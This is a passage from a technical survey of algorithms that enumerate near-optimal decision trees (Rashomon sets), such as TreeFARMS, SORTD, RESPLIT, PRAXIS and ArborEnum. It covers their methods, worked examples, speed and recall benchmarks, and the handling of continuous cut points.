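This saves space because many trees have the same objective. The number of errors is a whole number between 0 and n, the number of training cases, so there are roughly n different objectives, while there can be billions of trees. It also saves time, because TreeFARMS combines entries instead of individual trees. In an illustration by Xin and colleagues, one side of a split has 5 subtrees in 3 entries, and the other has 3 subtrees in 2 entries. That makes 15 possible trees but only 6 sums to calculate.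 One sum is above the threshold, which rules out one tree, and the other five sums cover the remaining 14.

Some sets, such as the 10^12 trees for COMPAS, are still too large to list in full, but the user can draw a random sample from the Model Set. Each entry also stores the number of trees it represents. The program picks a random number between 1 and the total number of trees, then uses these counts to find the corresponding tree.

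Suppose the number is 7 in the two-test example. The first two trees have an objective of 20, so number 7 is the fifth tree with an objective of 21. Four of the trees at 21 have F at the root. If those come first, number 7 is the first with H at the root. The counts for the smaller entries then determine the subtree on each side.

Each number leads to a different tree, so all 18 trees have the same probability. Choosing uniformly at random at each step would make some trees more likely than others. For example, if the program first chose one of the three objectives with equal probability, each of the two trees with objective 20 would have a probability of 1/6, and every other tree would have a probability of 1/24.

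### Comparison with repeated training

Before TreeFARMS, a researcher who wanted many good trees could train a model repeatedly on different samples of the data or use a method that generates trees at random. In 2022, Xin and colleagues compared TreeFARMS with four such approaches on ten data sets and gave each about the same amount of time.

BART draws trees from a probability distribution that favours trees that fit the data well. It normally adds up the predictions of many trees, but here each draw was a single tree. The second approach took the individual trees from a random forest. The other two ran CART and GOSDT repeatedly on random samples of the data.

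On Monk 2, TreeFARMS found about 10^8 trees in 46 seconds. BART produced 488 distinct trees in the same time. Most trees from the four alternatives were not in the Rashomon set. The table shows how many members of the set each method found per second on five of the data sets.

| Data set | TreeFARMS | BART | Random forest | CART | GOSDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk 2 | 2,280,000 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
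| COMPAS | 87,500 | 0.14 | 68.67 | 44.83 | 2.20 |
| Car Evaluation | 101 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| FICO | 21 | 0.00 | 3.17 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Congressional votes | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

GOSDT did poorly even though it finds the best tree for each sample. Many samples had the same best tree, and many of the other trees it found were not near-optimal on the full data.

The paper concludes that these alternatives find "at best a tiny sliver" of the Rashomon set. This is true for most of the data sets, but on FICO, where TreeFARMS needed more than an hour, the random forest found members at 15% of the rate of TreeFARMS. The set for the congressional votes contains only one tree, which three of the four alternatives also found. None of the alternatives can guarantee a complete list, so without TreeFARMS the researchers would not have known how many trees the other methods had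 missed.

### Listing the best trees first

TreeFARMS requires a threshold in advance and does not produce the trees in order of objective value. If the threshold is too high, the program may run out of time or memory, and an unfinished run may miss some of the best trees. Arslan and colleagues designed SORTD to avoid this by listing the trees from best to worst.

SORTD first finds the best tree with STreeD, an existing program for optimal trees, and stores the best objective of each subproblem that STreeD solves. It then keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each subproblem, which at first contains only the best one. SORTD adds the next-best subtree to a list only when that subtree is needed to build a larger tree.

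For a given question, each candidate tree combines a subtree from the list on one side with a subtree from the list on the other. The best combination uses the first subtree from each list. To find the next best, SORTD only needs to consider moving one step down one of the lists, because moving further down or moving down both cannot give a better tree. It puts these two candidates in a queue, removes the better one, adds the combinations one step down either list from it, and repeats.

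In an example by Arslan and colleagues, the left list starts with 0.10 and 0.40, and the right list starts with 0.10 and 0.32. The best combination has a total of 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. The next two candidates total 0.10 + 0.32 = 0.42 and 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50, so SORTD takes the one with 0.42 and leaves the other in the queue.

Each subproblem has a queue for every possible question, and the option of a single leaf. SORTD takes the candidate with the lowest objective from among the leaf and the queues, and adds it to the subproblem's list. It builds the lists for smaller subproblems in the same way. Like TreeFARMS, it groups subtrees with the same objective and gives each subproblem a budget that depends on the best possible subtree on the other side of the split.

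In the two-test example, both sides of either split have the list 10, 11, and the second entry stands for two subtrees. If we again count both labels for a tied leaf, the trees appear in this order:

| Step | Root question | Combinations | Objective | New trees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | 10 + 10 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | H | 10 + 10 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | F | 10 + 11 and 11 + 10 | 21 | 4 | 6 |
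| 4 | H | 10 + 11 and 11 + 10 | 21 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | F | 11 + 11 | 22 | 4 | 14 |
| 6 | H | 11 + 11 | 22 | 4 | 18 |

The pseudocode for SORTD gives a tied leaf only one label, so it would produce 8 of these trees, in the same order by objective. It also adds λ to the objective for each question instead of each leaf. Since a tree has one more leaf than questions, this does not change the order of trees that have at least one question.

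### Counting instead of splitting

SORTD speeds up the search over the last two levels of a tree by counting how many cases with each label have each feature and each pair of features. This avoids dividing the cases again for each question.

In the two-test example, 41 of the 50 ill patients are positive on F, 41 are positive on H, and 36 are positive on both. SORTD can therefore calculate that 41 − 36 = 5 are positive only on F, 5 are positive only on H, and 50 − 41 − 41 + 36 = 4 are negative on both. For the healthy patients, the counts are 9, 9 and 4, which give 5, 5 and 36. SORTD then has the number of ill and healthy patients for every combination of results, so it can calculate the errors of any tree with these two tests without going through the patients again.

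This method comes from MurTree, an earlier program that finds a single best tree. Arslan and colleagues adapted the method to return every tree within the budget. The two-test example has only two levels, so SORTD could solve it by counting alone. It would need the queues only for deeper trees.

If the user wants a limited number of trees, SORTD can produce the two-level subtrees in batches. It starts with a lower budget, equal to the objective value of a single leaf plus λ, and raises it in steps if it needs more subtrees.

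### Stopping before the list is complete

The objectives in SORTD's list never decrease, so if the user stops the program early, no missing tree is better than any tree already on the list. After step 4 in the example, the list contains all ten trees with an objective of at most 21, which is exactly the Rashomon set for a tolerance of 0.05. After step 3, the list contains both trees at 20 but only four of the eight at 21, so it is complete for a tolerance of 0 and also includes the four extra trees at 21.

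SORTD cannot list any trees until its first phase has finished and found the best one. TreeFARMS can also sort its trees efficiently, but only after it has found them all. Arslan and colleagues examined the order in which TreeFARMS returns its trees and found that, in some cases, a user would have to go through almost the whole list to find every tree whose objective was among the lowest 20% of the distinct values.

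If a SORTD user asks for a number of trees instead of setting a tolerance, the list may be much longer than requested, because the program adds all the trees in a group at once. In some tests, it returned more than ten times as many trees as requested. A short list can still be useful, because on most data sets the top 100 trees gave nearly the same leading variables as the top 10,000.

### Time and memory

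Arslan and colleagues compared SORTD with TreeFARMS on 30 data sets with 10 to 92 features. They used depth limits of 3, 4 and 5, leaf penalties of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and sets of ten to a million trees. They first used SORTD to calculate the tolerance for each set size, then gave both programs 300 seconds to list the whole set.

The table shows average times in seconds for some of the data sets with λ = 0.01.

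| Data set | Cases | Features | TreeFARMS, depth 4 | SORTD, depth 4 | TreeFARMS, depth 5 | SORTD, depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| messidor | 1,151 | 24 | 5 | <1 | 33 | <1 |
| spect | 267 | 22 | 33 | <1 | >300 | <1 |
| hepatitis | 137 | 34 | 125 | <1 | >300 | 72 |
| kr-vs-kp | 3,196 | 38 | 46 | <1 | >300 | 11 |
| HTRU2 | 17,898 | 57 | 198 | 8 | 224 | 117 |
| haberman | 306 | 92 | >300 | 3 | >300 | 133 |

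The number of features often affects running time more than the number of cases does. The haberman data set has only 306 cases but 92 features, and SORTD took longer on it at depth 5 than on HTRU2, which has almost 18,000 cases. Useless splits can also take up much of the time. Excluding splits whose two leaves have the same label cut SORTD's average time for hepatitis at depth 5 from 72 seconds to 1.

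At depth 4, SORTD was on average 87 times as fast as TreeFARMS with λ = 0.001, 69 times as fast with λ = 0.01 and 16 times as fast with λ = 0.1. At depth 5, it was 24, 25 and 6 times as fast for the same values of λ. These averages are geometric means that count runs that timed out as 300 seconds, so they underestimate the difference when only TreeFARMS timed out. When the researchers repeated the runs that had timed out, this time with a one-hour limit, SORTD was 326 times as fast at depth 4 and 197 times as fast at depth 5. These repeated runs include only cases that were difficult for TreeFARMS, so they overestimate SORTD's usual advantage.

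SORTD also needed much less memory. In most tests it used less than one gigabyte, while TreeFARMS used all 100 gigabytes available on the biodeg data set at depth 5 with λ = 0.01. The paper's tables show an exception on HTRU2 at depth 5 with λ = 0.1, where SORTD averaged 51 seconds and 5 gigabytes and TreeFARMS averaged 35 seconds and 2 gigabytes, although the paper describes SORTD as consistently faster and more memory-efficient. The high penalty λ leaves less computation for SORTD to save.

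The researchers also left four of the hardest data sets out of the tests because SORTD ran out of memory while they were calculating the tolerances, a step that needs more memory than an ordinary run. In later tests by Heile and colleagues, TreeFARMS was faster than SORTD on three data sets with between 65,000 and 1.2 million cases.

### Regression trees

TreeFARMS handles only classification, but SORTD can also list near-optimal regression trees, which predict a number, such as a patient's blood pressure, instead of a label. Each leaf predicts the average for the training cases that reach it, and the objective adds up the squared errors and the leaf penalties. SORTD's method works whenever the objective values of a split's two sides can be added and the program can rank any two subtrees by those values. A combined score for accuracy and fairness may not allow this ranking, so users have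 to calculate fairness after listing the trees.

*Optimal Sparse Regression Trees* (2022) had already extended GOSDT to find a single optimal regression tree, using a new lower bound based on k-means clustering. A tree with k leaves divides the cases into k groups, so its squared error cannot be lower than that of the best possible division into k groups. This best division is quick to calculate because it ignores the features.

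Arslan and colleagues tested SORTD on 12 regression data sets with λ = 0.01, a tolerance of 1.0 and a maximum of a million trees. It finished within 300 seconds on 11 of them at depth 4 and on 9 at depth 5. On the largest, which had more than two million cases but only 15 features, it took 53 seconds at depth 4 and 134 at depth 5.

They also ran CART and STreeD repeatedly on random halves of three data sets, the same way Xin and colleagues had tested repeated training for classification. On one data set, SORTD listed the whole Rashomon set within two seconds, while the other programs found only a fraction of it in a minute.

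Regression generally takes longer than classification. The researchers attribute this to regression having more distinct objective values, since squared errors are not limited to whole numbers. Fewer subtrees have exactly the same objective value, so grouping them saves less work. SORTD treats objective values as equal if they differ by no more than 0.0001, and a larger margin would probably make it faster.

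## Approximating the set when exact listing is too slow

Even SORTD can be slow when a data set has several hundred features. In tests by Heile and colleagues, it took about 34 hours to list the near-optimal trees for Churn, which has 5,000 cases and 472 features. Approximate methods save time by skipping parts of the search that are unlikely to matter, so they can miss trees that belong to the set.

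### Where greedy choices do little harm

Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, looked for the parts of a tree where a greedy choice is good enough. They used TreeFARMS to list near-optimal trees for six data sets and measured the share of questions in these trees that a greedy algorithm would also have chosen for the same cases. This share generally rose from the root towards the leaves.

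They also compared each subtree with a greedy subtree that had the same number of leaves. Every data set had some near-optimal trees in which the greedy subtree's disadvantage shrank with each level down. Such trees were more common when the leaf penalty was high. A likely reason the disadvantage shrank is that the question at the root determines which cases reach every later question, while a question just above the leaves affects few cases and no later questions.

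Their program SPLIT uses this pattern to find a single tree. The user chooses a lookahead depth, and SPLIT tries every combination of questions down to that depth, completing each one with greedy subtrees. It keeps the best result, then replaces its greedy subtrees with optimal ones. If at least one optimal tree is greedy below the lookahead depth, SPLIT is certain to find an optimal tree.

SPLIT saves time by dividing one deep search into two shallow ones. With k features and a depth limit of 5, a full search takes time of order k^5 in the worst case. With a lookahead depth of 2, both stages of SPLIT take time of order k^3. For 50 features, that is 125,000 steps instead of 312,500,000, ignoring constant factors.

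LicketySPLIT is faster still. It tries every question at the root, completes the tree greedily on each side, and keeps the question with the best total objective. It then repeats this on each side of the chosen split, down the tree. Its running time is of order nk²d² for n cases, k questions and depth d. Its tree never has a worse training objective than the greedy one.

One level of lookahead is enough to predict the disease that people have exactly when one of two tests is positive and the other negative. Neither test is useful alone, but when LicketySPLIT tries one at the root, the greedy algorithm can use the other to separate the ill from the healthy perfectly. LicketySPLIT therefore starts with one of the two tests. It can still fail if people are ill exactly when an odd number of three tests is positive, because after the first split, the other two tests are again useful only together.

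### RESPLIT

RESPLIT extends this approach from one tree to many. It first runs TreeFARMS on the upper levels only, using greedy subtrees for everything below. This produces a list of upper parts that are near-optimal with this completion. RESPLIT then runs TreeFARMS again below each upper part and keeps every subtree that is at least as good as the greedy one.

The second step can lose many trees. In the two-test example with one level of lookahead, RESPLIT finds the upper parts that start with F and with H. Among the F-positive patients, the greedy subtree is a single leaf with an objective value of 10. The two subtrees that split on H each have a value of 11, so RESPLIT drops them, although a whole tree containing either one would still be within the threshold of 22. The same happens in the other groups, and RESPLIT returns only 2 of the 18 trees.

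RESPLIT can also return trees that do not belong to the set. It measures the tolerance from the best tree with a greedy lower part, so the threshold is too high if that tree is worse than the true best. Babbar and colleagues counted how many of the returned trees were in the true set, using a depth limit of 5, λ = 0.02 and an additive tolerance of 0.01. They also averaged each variable's importance over ten resampled versions of the data and compared it with the result from the complete sets.

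| Data set | Trees returned | In the Rashomon set | In the set or within 0.01 of it | Correlation of variable importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 27 | 27 (100%) | 100% | 1.000 |
| Bike | 380 | 370 (97%) | 100% | 0.999 |
| HELOC | 542 | 528 (97%) | 100% | 0.979 |
| Netherlands | 112 | 102 (91%) | 100% | 0.932 |
| Spambase | 1,422 | 850 (60%) | 93% | 0.930 |
| HIV | 460 | 243 (53%) | 98% | 0.959 |

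The high correlations suggest that RESPLIT is adequate for ranking variables by average importance. But the table omits recall, the share of the true Rashomon set that a method finds. Even a method that returned only the best tree would have a perfect score in the third column.

*Efficient Rashomon Set Approximation for Decision Trees* (2025) introduced a method called LicketyRESPLIT and reported that it usually found nearly the whole set, using far less time and memory than earlier methods. The paper's abstract is almost identical to that of the 2026 PRAXIS paper, so the two methods are probably stages of the same project.

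### How PRAXIS works

PRAXIS, the method of Heile and colleagues, searches the full depth instead of dividing trees into upper and lower parts. To decide which splits to discard, it uses a proxy, a fast algorithm whose tree stands in for the best subtree. The default proxy is a modified version of LicketySPLIT.

PRAXIS starts with a budget for the whole tree. The user can specify it directly or let the program multiply the objective of the proxy's tree by 1 + ε. For each subproblem, PRAXIS then takes these steps:

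1. It calculates the cost of a single leaf with each label and keeps every leaf that fits the budget.
2. It stops if no depth is left or if the budget is less than the penalty for two leaves, since every split creates at least two.
3. For each question, it runs the proxy on both sides and adds the two costs. If the sum exceeds the budget, it discards the split.
4. For each remaining question, it gives each side its own budget and repeats the procedure there.

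In the two-test example, the proxy's value for each group of patients equals the lower bound that TreeFARMS uses. With the budget of 22, PRAXIS therefore keeps the same splits as TreeFARMS and finds all 18 trees, including the 16 that RESPLIT misses.

On larger problems, the proxy's objective value is often higher than the lower bound, so TreeFARMS may spend a long time on splits that lead to no qualifying tree. The proxy's value is that of an actual subtree, so every split PRAXIS keeps leads to at least one qualifying tree, the one that uses the proxy's subtrees.

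With the default proxy, the running time is at most of order |R| × nk³d³, where |R| is the number of trees within the budget. The exact methods and RESPLIT can need exponential time for each tree they return.

### Loosening the budgets

When PRAXIS searches one side of a split, it has not yet found the best subtree on the other side. It begins with the proxy's cost for that other side, which may be too high, and corrects the budget when it finds a better subtree.

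Suppose the budget for a split is 22 and the proxy gives objective values of 12 on the left and 9 on the right. The best subtrees have values of 10 and 8.

| Search | Budget for this side | Best subtree found |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 22 − 9 = 13 | 10 |
| Right | 22 − 10 = 12 | 8 |
| Left again | 22 − 8 = 14 | 10 |

If PRAXIS had used the proxy's objective value for the left side, the right side's budget would have been only 22 − 12 = 10. PRAXIS would then have missed right-hand subtrees with objective values of 11 or 12, even though they qualify when combined with the best left-hand subtree. The second search on the left can likewise keep splits that the first discarded. PRAXIS stops after this search because it found no better left-hand subtree, so the right side's budget stays the same.

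Costs are whole numbers and each new round requires an improvement of at least 1, so the number of searches is limited. For each split, PRAXIS searches the two sides at most 2 × min(P_L − O_L, P_R − O_R) + 2 times in total, where P is the proxy's cost on each side and O is the lowest possible cost on that side. In this example the limit is 2 × 1 + 2 = 4, and PRAXIS runs three searches.

### How a qualifying tree gets lost

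Every tree that PRAXIS returns is within its budget, because the program computes each tree's actual objective. If the budget came from a proxy tree that was not optimal, the budget may be higher than the true threshold. PRAXIS can list its trees in order of objective, so those more than ε above the best tree found are easy to drop. If that best tree is optimal, all the remaining trees belong to the true set.

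A tree can still be missing because PRAXIS discarded one of its splits. Suppose the best objective is 20, the budget is 22, and a split on age separates 60 younger patients from 40 older ones. For the younger patients, the proxy and the best subtree both have an objective of 17. The older patients are ill if and only if exactly one of tests F and H is positive, and each of the four combinations of results occurs in ten of them.

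The best subtree for the older patients splits on both tests. It has four leaves and no errors, so its objective is 4. The whole tree has an objective of 17 + 4 = 21 and belongs to the set. Suppose the proxy is a greedy algorithm that stops when no single split reduces the number of errors. It gives the older patients a single leaf with 20 errors, for an objective of 21. The proxy objectives add up to 17 + 21 = 38, so PRAXIS discards the split on age and misses this tree.

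The default proxy would find the four-leaf subtree because it looks one level ahead, but it can fail on patterns with three tests. Smaller errors can also eliminate a split. If the proxy had found a subtree for the older patients that cost 6 instead of 4, the sum would have been 23, which is still high enough for PRAXIS to discard the split.

### When a tree is certain to be found

Theorem 3.5 gives a condition that guarantees PRAXIS finds a particular tree. Each question in the tree has a frontier cut, which consists of the two branches below the question and every branch that leads off the path from the root to it. Each training case belongs to exactly one of these branches.

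The condition is that the proxy costs of the branches in the frontier cut add up to no more than the initial budget B. In symbols, if C(v) is the frontier cut of question v, then

Σ Proxy(u) ≤ B, summed over all u in C(v), for every question v in the tree.

Suppose a tree's first question is F and its second, for F-positive patients only, is H. The frontier cut of the first question consists of the F-positive and F-negative patients, whose proxy costs total 10 + 10 = 20. The frontier cut of the second consists of the F-negative patients and the two groups below H, whose proxy costs total 10 + 5 + 6 = 21. Both sums are within the budget of 22, so PRAXIS is certain to find this tree. It may also find trees that fail this condition, because it loosens the budgets when it finds better subtrees.

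The user can also start with a larger budget. Corollary 3.6 gives a slack factor σ that is large enough to recover a chosen tree t:

B = σ × (1 + ε) × Proxy(whole data set), with σ = max{1, (β/α) × η}.

Here α is the proxy's objective on the whole data set divided by the best possible objective. β is the largest value of the same ratio at any question in t, computed on only the cases that reach that question. η is the objective of t divided by the threshold, so it is 1 for a tree at the threshold and smaller for better trees.

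Suppose the best objective is 20 and ε = 0.10. If the proxy is exact for the whole data set but up to 10% too high further down the tree, then α = 1 and β = 1.10. For a tree at the threshold, σ = 1.10, so the budget must rise from 22 to 24.2. For the best tree, η = 20/22 and σ = 1, so no extra budget is necessary. Trees near the threshold are easier to lose because they leave less room for the proxy's errors. If the proxy's relative error is no larger further down than at the root, no tree requires extra budget.

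In practice, the user does not know α or β, because calculating them requires the optimal subtrees. A simpler result is that if the proxy's objective is never more than c times that of the best subtree, PRAXIS returns every tree with an objective of at most B/c. But no fast proxy is likely to have a fixed c for all data sets, given the hardness result of Koch, Strassle and Tan.

### Recall

Heile and colleagues compared PRAXIS with exact enumeration on 22 data sets, using a depth limit of 5 and a tolerance of 0.03. They ran each comparison on five bootstrap samples, drawn at random from the data with replacement. With λ = 0.02, PRAXIS found every tree on 20 of the 22 data sets, and the lowest average recall was 0.994. With λ = 0.005, average recall rounded to 1.000 on 14 data sets and was lowest, at 0.984, on the online shopper data.

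The researchers describe the recall as near-perfect on all the data sets they tested, but their appendix, which covers more data sets and lower penalties with ten bootstraps each, contains some weaker results.

| Data set | Cases | Features | λ = 0.02 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.005 | λ = 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype | 581,012 | 45 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Electricity | 38,474 | 94 | 1.000 | 0.963 | 0.980 | 0.987 |
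| Madeline | 3,140 | 76 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.905 |
| Heart | 297 | 42 | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| Monk 2 | 601 | 17 | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.914 | 0.887 |

Recall also varied widely between bootstraps, which the averages don't show. For Heart with λ = 0.01, the standard deviation was 0.22, so PRAXIS must have missed a large part of the set on at least one sample. According to the paper, recall tends to be lower on small data sets, which exact methods can handle quickly. There is therefore little reason to use an approximation for Heart and Monk 2.

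The choice of proxy greatly affects recall on some data sets. With a greedy proxy in place of the default, average recall stayed above 0.85 on most data sets, but it fell from 1.000 to 0.240 on TicTacToe with λ = 0.02 and from 0.999 to 0.014 on Madelon with λ = 0.01. PRAXIS can also use a proxy that looks two levels ahead, but this usually makes it about ten times slower.

Measuring recall requires a complete list of trees, but SORTD sometimes found fewer trees than PRAXIS did with an optimal proxy. The researchers believe this happens because SORTD keeps only one of two features that have the same value for every case. If test G always gave the same result as test F, SORTD would list only one of the trees "F" and "G". The researchers therefore counted the trees at each objective value with both programs and used the higher count.

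### Results without an exact list

On four large data sets, exact methods needed more than 40 hours or 200 gigabytes of memory, so the researchers compared PRAXIS only with other approximations. They estimated the threshold from the best tree any method found. RESPLIT returned none or only a small fraction of the trees within this threshold. On Churn and Electricity, PRAXIS found more than a million trees better than RESPLIT's best.

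Running LicketySPLIT repeatedly on bootstrap samples for as long as PRAXIS ran did no better than RESPLIT. PRAXIS's results therefore come from how it searches, since its proxy, LicketySPLIT, finds few of the trees on its own. This comparison cannot measure PRAXIS's recall because it omits trees that every method missed.

STreeD can find a single optimal tree on most of these data sets, so the researchers could still use it to check whether PRAXIS found the best tree. With a tolerance of 0.03, the best tree from PRAXIS had the optimal objective on every data set where both programs finished, for λ = 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. With a tolerance of 0, PRAXIS found the optimum on all 50 data sets at λ = 0.02, but missed it on two at λ = 0.01 and three at λ = 0.005.

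The paper describes the excess in these five cases as very small and gives 0.069% as an example. The largest in its tables is 1.9%, on Monk 2 with λ = 0.01, where the optimal objective, counted in whole cases, was 208. PRAXIS found a tree at 212 with a tolerance of 0, one at 209 with 0.01, and the optimum with 0.03. The larger tolerances let it keep splits whose proxy values had been slightly too high.

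### Which trees are missing

For each data set with imperfect recall, Heile and colleagues recorded the objectives of the missing trees. With a tolerance of 0.03, the best third of the allowed range covers trees whose objectives are up to 1% above the best. In every combination of data set and penalty, at most about 3% of the missing trees were in this third, and usually none were. In most combinations, more than 90% were in the worst third. On some data sets, most of the missing trees had the highest objective in the near-optimal set.

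This agrees with the theory, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the set grows so quickly with the tolerance that most of its trees are near the threshold anyway. The figures show where the missing trees are, but not what share of trees is missing at each objective value. Recall was about the same when the researchers used the slightly higher threshold based on the proxy's tree, so trees further from the optimum may not be much harder to find.

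The paper argues that the missing trees are unlikely to change later analyses. A simple calculation supports this for averages of quantities between 0 and 1, such as the share of trees that use a certain test. If recall is 0.984, the average over the trees found differs from the average over the full set by at most 0.016. If recall is 0.887, as on Monk 2, the difference can be as large as 0.113.

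Analyses that depend on extremes have no such limit. A single missing tree could be the only one that gives a certain patient a different diagnosis, or the one that relies least on a certain variable. High recall makes PRAXIS likely to find the fairest tree in the set, for example, but only if that tree is no harder to find than the others.

PRAXIS systematically misses trees with subtrees that its proxy, LicketySPLIT, cannot find, and LicketySPLIT has most difficulty with variables that are useful only in combination. The set could therefore appear to rely less on such variables than it does. The low recall on Monk 2 fits this explanation, since the label there depends on whether exactly two of six attributes have their first value. The paper does not test this explanation, because its analysis sorts the missing trees by objective and does not compare their variables or predictions with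 those of the trees found.

A user can look for missing trees by running PRAXIS again with a larger budget and keeping only the trees within the original one. The second run finds every tree the first run found, and Heile and colleagues note in their work on ArborEnum that it can also find trees within the original budget that the first run missed. If the second run adds trees that use different variables or change some patients' diagnoses, the first list was too incomplete to support conclusions about variables or diagnoses. If it adds none, trees may still be missing, because both runs use the same proxy.

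## Handling continuous measurements

Most of these programs need yes/no features, so the user chooses cut points for measurements such as age or a blood value. Those cut points determine which trees can appear on the list.

Suppose test F in the two-test example is a blood value that differs for every patient, and the laboratory calls it positive above a cut with 50 patients on each side. The tree "F" has an objective of 20 cases. Moving the cut past one patient changes only that patient's label, so the objective changes by one. Moving it past two patients changes the objective by at most two. If 20 remains the best objective, the two nearest cuts on each side give four more two-leaf trees within the threshold of 22. These trees may give conflicting labels to patients close to the cut, even if F and H originally gave those patients the same label.

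### The number of possible cuts

Any two cuts between the same neighbouring values split the training cases identically, so a measurement with u different values needs at most u − 1 cuts, usually placed at the midpoints. Babbar and colleagues point out that using all the midpoints preserves the best tree, while coarser methods may lose it.

Splitting at every midpoint can create a very large number of yes/no features. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (McTavish, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) reports that this takes COMPAS from 7 features to 134, and a Dutch data set on reoffending from 9 to 53,890. With p yes/no features, the earlier formula gives p³ + 1 trees of depth 2, which is about 1.6 × 10^14 for the Dutch data. The formula overcounts because "over 40?" and "over 50?" are not independent questions, but a program that treats them as unrelated features has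 to deal with all these combinations.

Most users therefore supply fewer cuts. A list that is complete for those cuts lacks every tree in the full Rashomon set that needs another cut. It can also contain trees outside the full set, because the threshold depends on the best objective. If the best tree with coarse cuts scores 20 and a finer cut gives a tree that scores 18, the threshold at a tolerance of 0.10 falls from 22 to 19.8. Every tree on the coarse list scores at least 20, so none of them is in the full set.

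### Quantile cuts

Quantile cuts divide the cases into groups of roughly equal size, so three cuts give quarters. They are quick to calculate, but because they ignore the labels, they may miss the point at which the risk of disease changes. For PRAXIS, Heile and colleagues used quantiles on very large data sets. They prepared a diabetes data set twice, with about 6 and 500 candidate quantiles per measurement, which gave 33 and 121 features respectively. Many of the 500 quantiles must have coincided, since the data are survey answers, which take few different values.

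In the ArborEnum paper, Heile and colleagues prove a limit on how much the objective can worsen when trees may use only some of the possible cuts. Suppose every possible cut is within δ cases of an available one. A tree of depth d contains at most 2^d − 1 questions, and moving each one to the nearest available cut adds at most δ errors. The best objective with the available cuts is therefore at most (2^d − 1) × δ cases worse than the best with all cuts. For K quantile cuts and n cases without ties, δ is at most n/(K + 1), rounded up.

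This guarantee is weak. With three cuts, 100 patients and depth 2, it allows 3 × 25 = 75 extra errors, although a single leaf makes only 50. With 99 cuts, 10,000 patients and depth 5, it allows 3,100. Actual losses in accuracy seem much smaller. *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (Brita, van der Linden and Demirović, 2025) compared optimal trees of depth three on 16 data sets. Trees that could use every cut had test accuracy 0.7% higher on average than trees restricted to coarse cuts, and 5% higher than CART.

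### Threshold guessing

Threshold guessing, the method of McTavish and colleagues, takes its cuts from a boosted ensemble. This is a collection of small trees trained one after another, each to correct the errors of those before it. The method has four steps:

1. Train the ensemble and collect every cut that its trees use.
2. Rank the cuts by importance and remove the least important one.
3. Train the ensemble again with the remaining cuts.
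4. Repeat the removal until accuracy on the training cases falls.

The best single tree that uses only the remaining cuts is guaranteed to have an objective no higher than the original ensemble's error rate plus λ times the number of leaves in any single tree that reproduces the reduced ensemble's predictions on the training cases. If the ensemble's error rate is 0.15, λ is 0.01 and a tree with 8 leaves reproduces the predictions, the best objective is at most 0.23. The guarantee is weaker if the ensemble is inaccurate or if only a very large tree can reproduce its predictions.

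McTavish and colleagues tested the method on seven data sets with a depth limit of 5. It made GOSDT and DL8.5 faster by orders of magnitude, with little change in accuracy. They also found that a poor ensemble can lead to a poor tree, so they advise checking the ensemble's accuracy first.

For the Rashomon set, however, the removal step discards useful information. If tests F and G always agree, removing G does not harm the ensemble, but it drops every tree that uses G from the list. The same can happen with two neighbouring cuts or two closely related blood values. Heile and colleagues likewise consider threshold guessing effective for finding one good tree but less suitable for describing many.

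### Ruling out neighbouring cuts

ArborEnum, which Heile and colleagues published in August 2026, can consider every cut without evaluating each one separately. It applies the fact behind the blood-value example to whole subtrees.

Suppose the best subtrees on the two sides of a cut have a total objective of P, and another cut lies k cases away. If we used the second cut's best subtrees with the first cut, only the k cases between the cuts would change sides, so the total would rise by at most k. Since P is the lowest total for the first cut, the lowest total for the second must be at least P − k.

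The paper illustrates this with a cut that has an objective value of 85 when the limit is 75. A cut 8 cases away has a value of at least 85 − 8 = 77, so ArborEnum can discard it without solving either side. A cut 12 cases away could have a value as low as 73, and one exactly 10 cases away could have a value of 75, which is still within the limit, so the program must consider both. The program counts only cases that reach the current node, so two cuts that are far apart in the full data may be close together further down the tree.

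ArborEnum first evaluates the middle cut of a range. If this cut exceeds the budget, the program discards nearby cuts and continues with the middle of each remaining part. For example, with 100 different values and a budget of 22, a middle cut that has an objective of 40 rules out all cuts up to 17 cases away on either side, so one evaluation eliminates 35 cuts, including the middle one. If the middle cut fits the budget, ArborEnum builds its subtrees and searches both halves.

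A second rule applies when a cut exceeds the budget even though one side is already a single leaf without errors. Moving the cut to shrink that side cannot reduce its objective value, and the other side only gains cases, so ArborEnum can discard all cuts in that direction.

The neighbour rule comes from ConTree, Brita and colleagues' program for finding a single optimal tree. In their tests with depth-two trees, the rule avoided 91.1% of the evaluations on average. ArborEnum's version compares each cut with the budget instead of the best score so far, and also accounts for the leaf penalty.

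### A graph that can grow

ArborEnum stores its trees in an AND/OR graph. Each OR node represents a subproblem, where the tree can either end in a leaf or use one of several splits. Each split is an AND node because it needs both a left and a right subtree. Choosing a leaf or a split at each OR node gives a complete tree.

Earlier programs also used graphs of this kind, but ArborEnum keeps exactly one OR node for each subproblem, whatever its budget. PRAXIS stores a separate copy of a group of cases for each order of questions that leads to it. At depth 5, five questions can be asked in 120 orders, so the copies can use a lot of memory.

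If ArborEnum reaches a group again with a larger budget, it extends the existing node. If the new budget is smaller, it reuses the node and omits subtrees that exceed that budget when assembling the trees. It also stores the objective values of cuts it has already evaluated, so it can compare them with a new budget without solving the two sides again.

The benefit varies greatly. On COMPAS, with λ = 0.005 and a tolerance of 0.05, sharing reduced the number of OR nodes from 412 million to 1.7 million and made the search about 12 times faster. On many other data sets, the running time hardly changed.

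### Exact and approximate versions

Like PRAXIS, ArborEnum uses a proxy to estimate the objective value of each side of a split. If the proxy always finds the best subtree, the neighbour rule is exact and ArborEnum lists the whole Rashomon set. With a faster proxy, moving k cases might change the estimate by more than k, so the rule can discard a cut that a tree in the set uses.

Heile and colleagues tested three fast proxies:

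- LicketySNIP adapts LicketySPLIT to ordered cuts and can use all of them.
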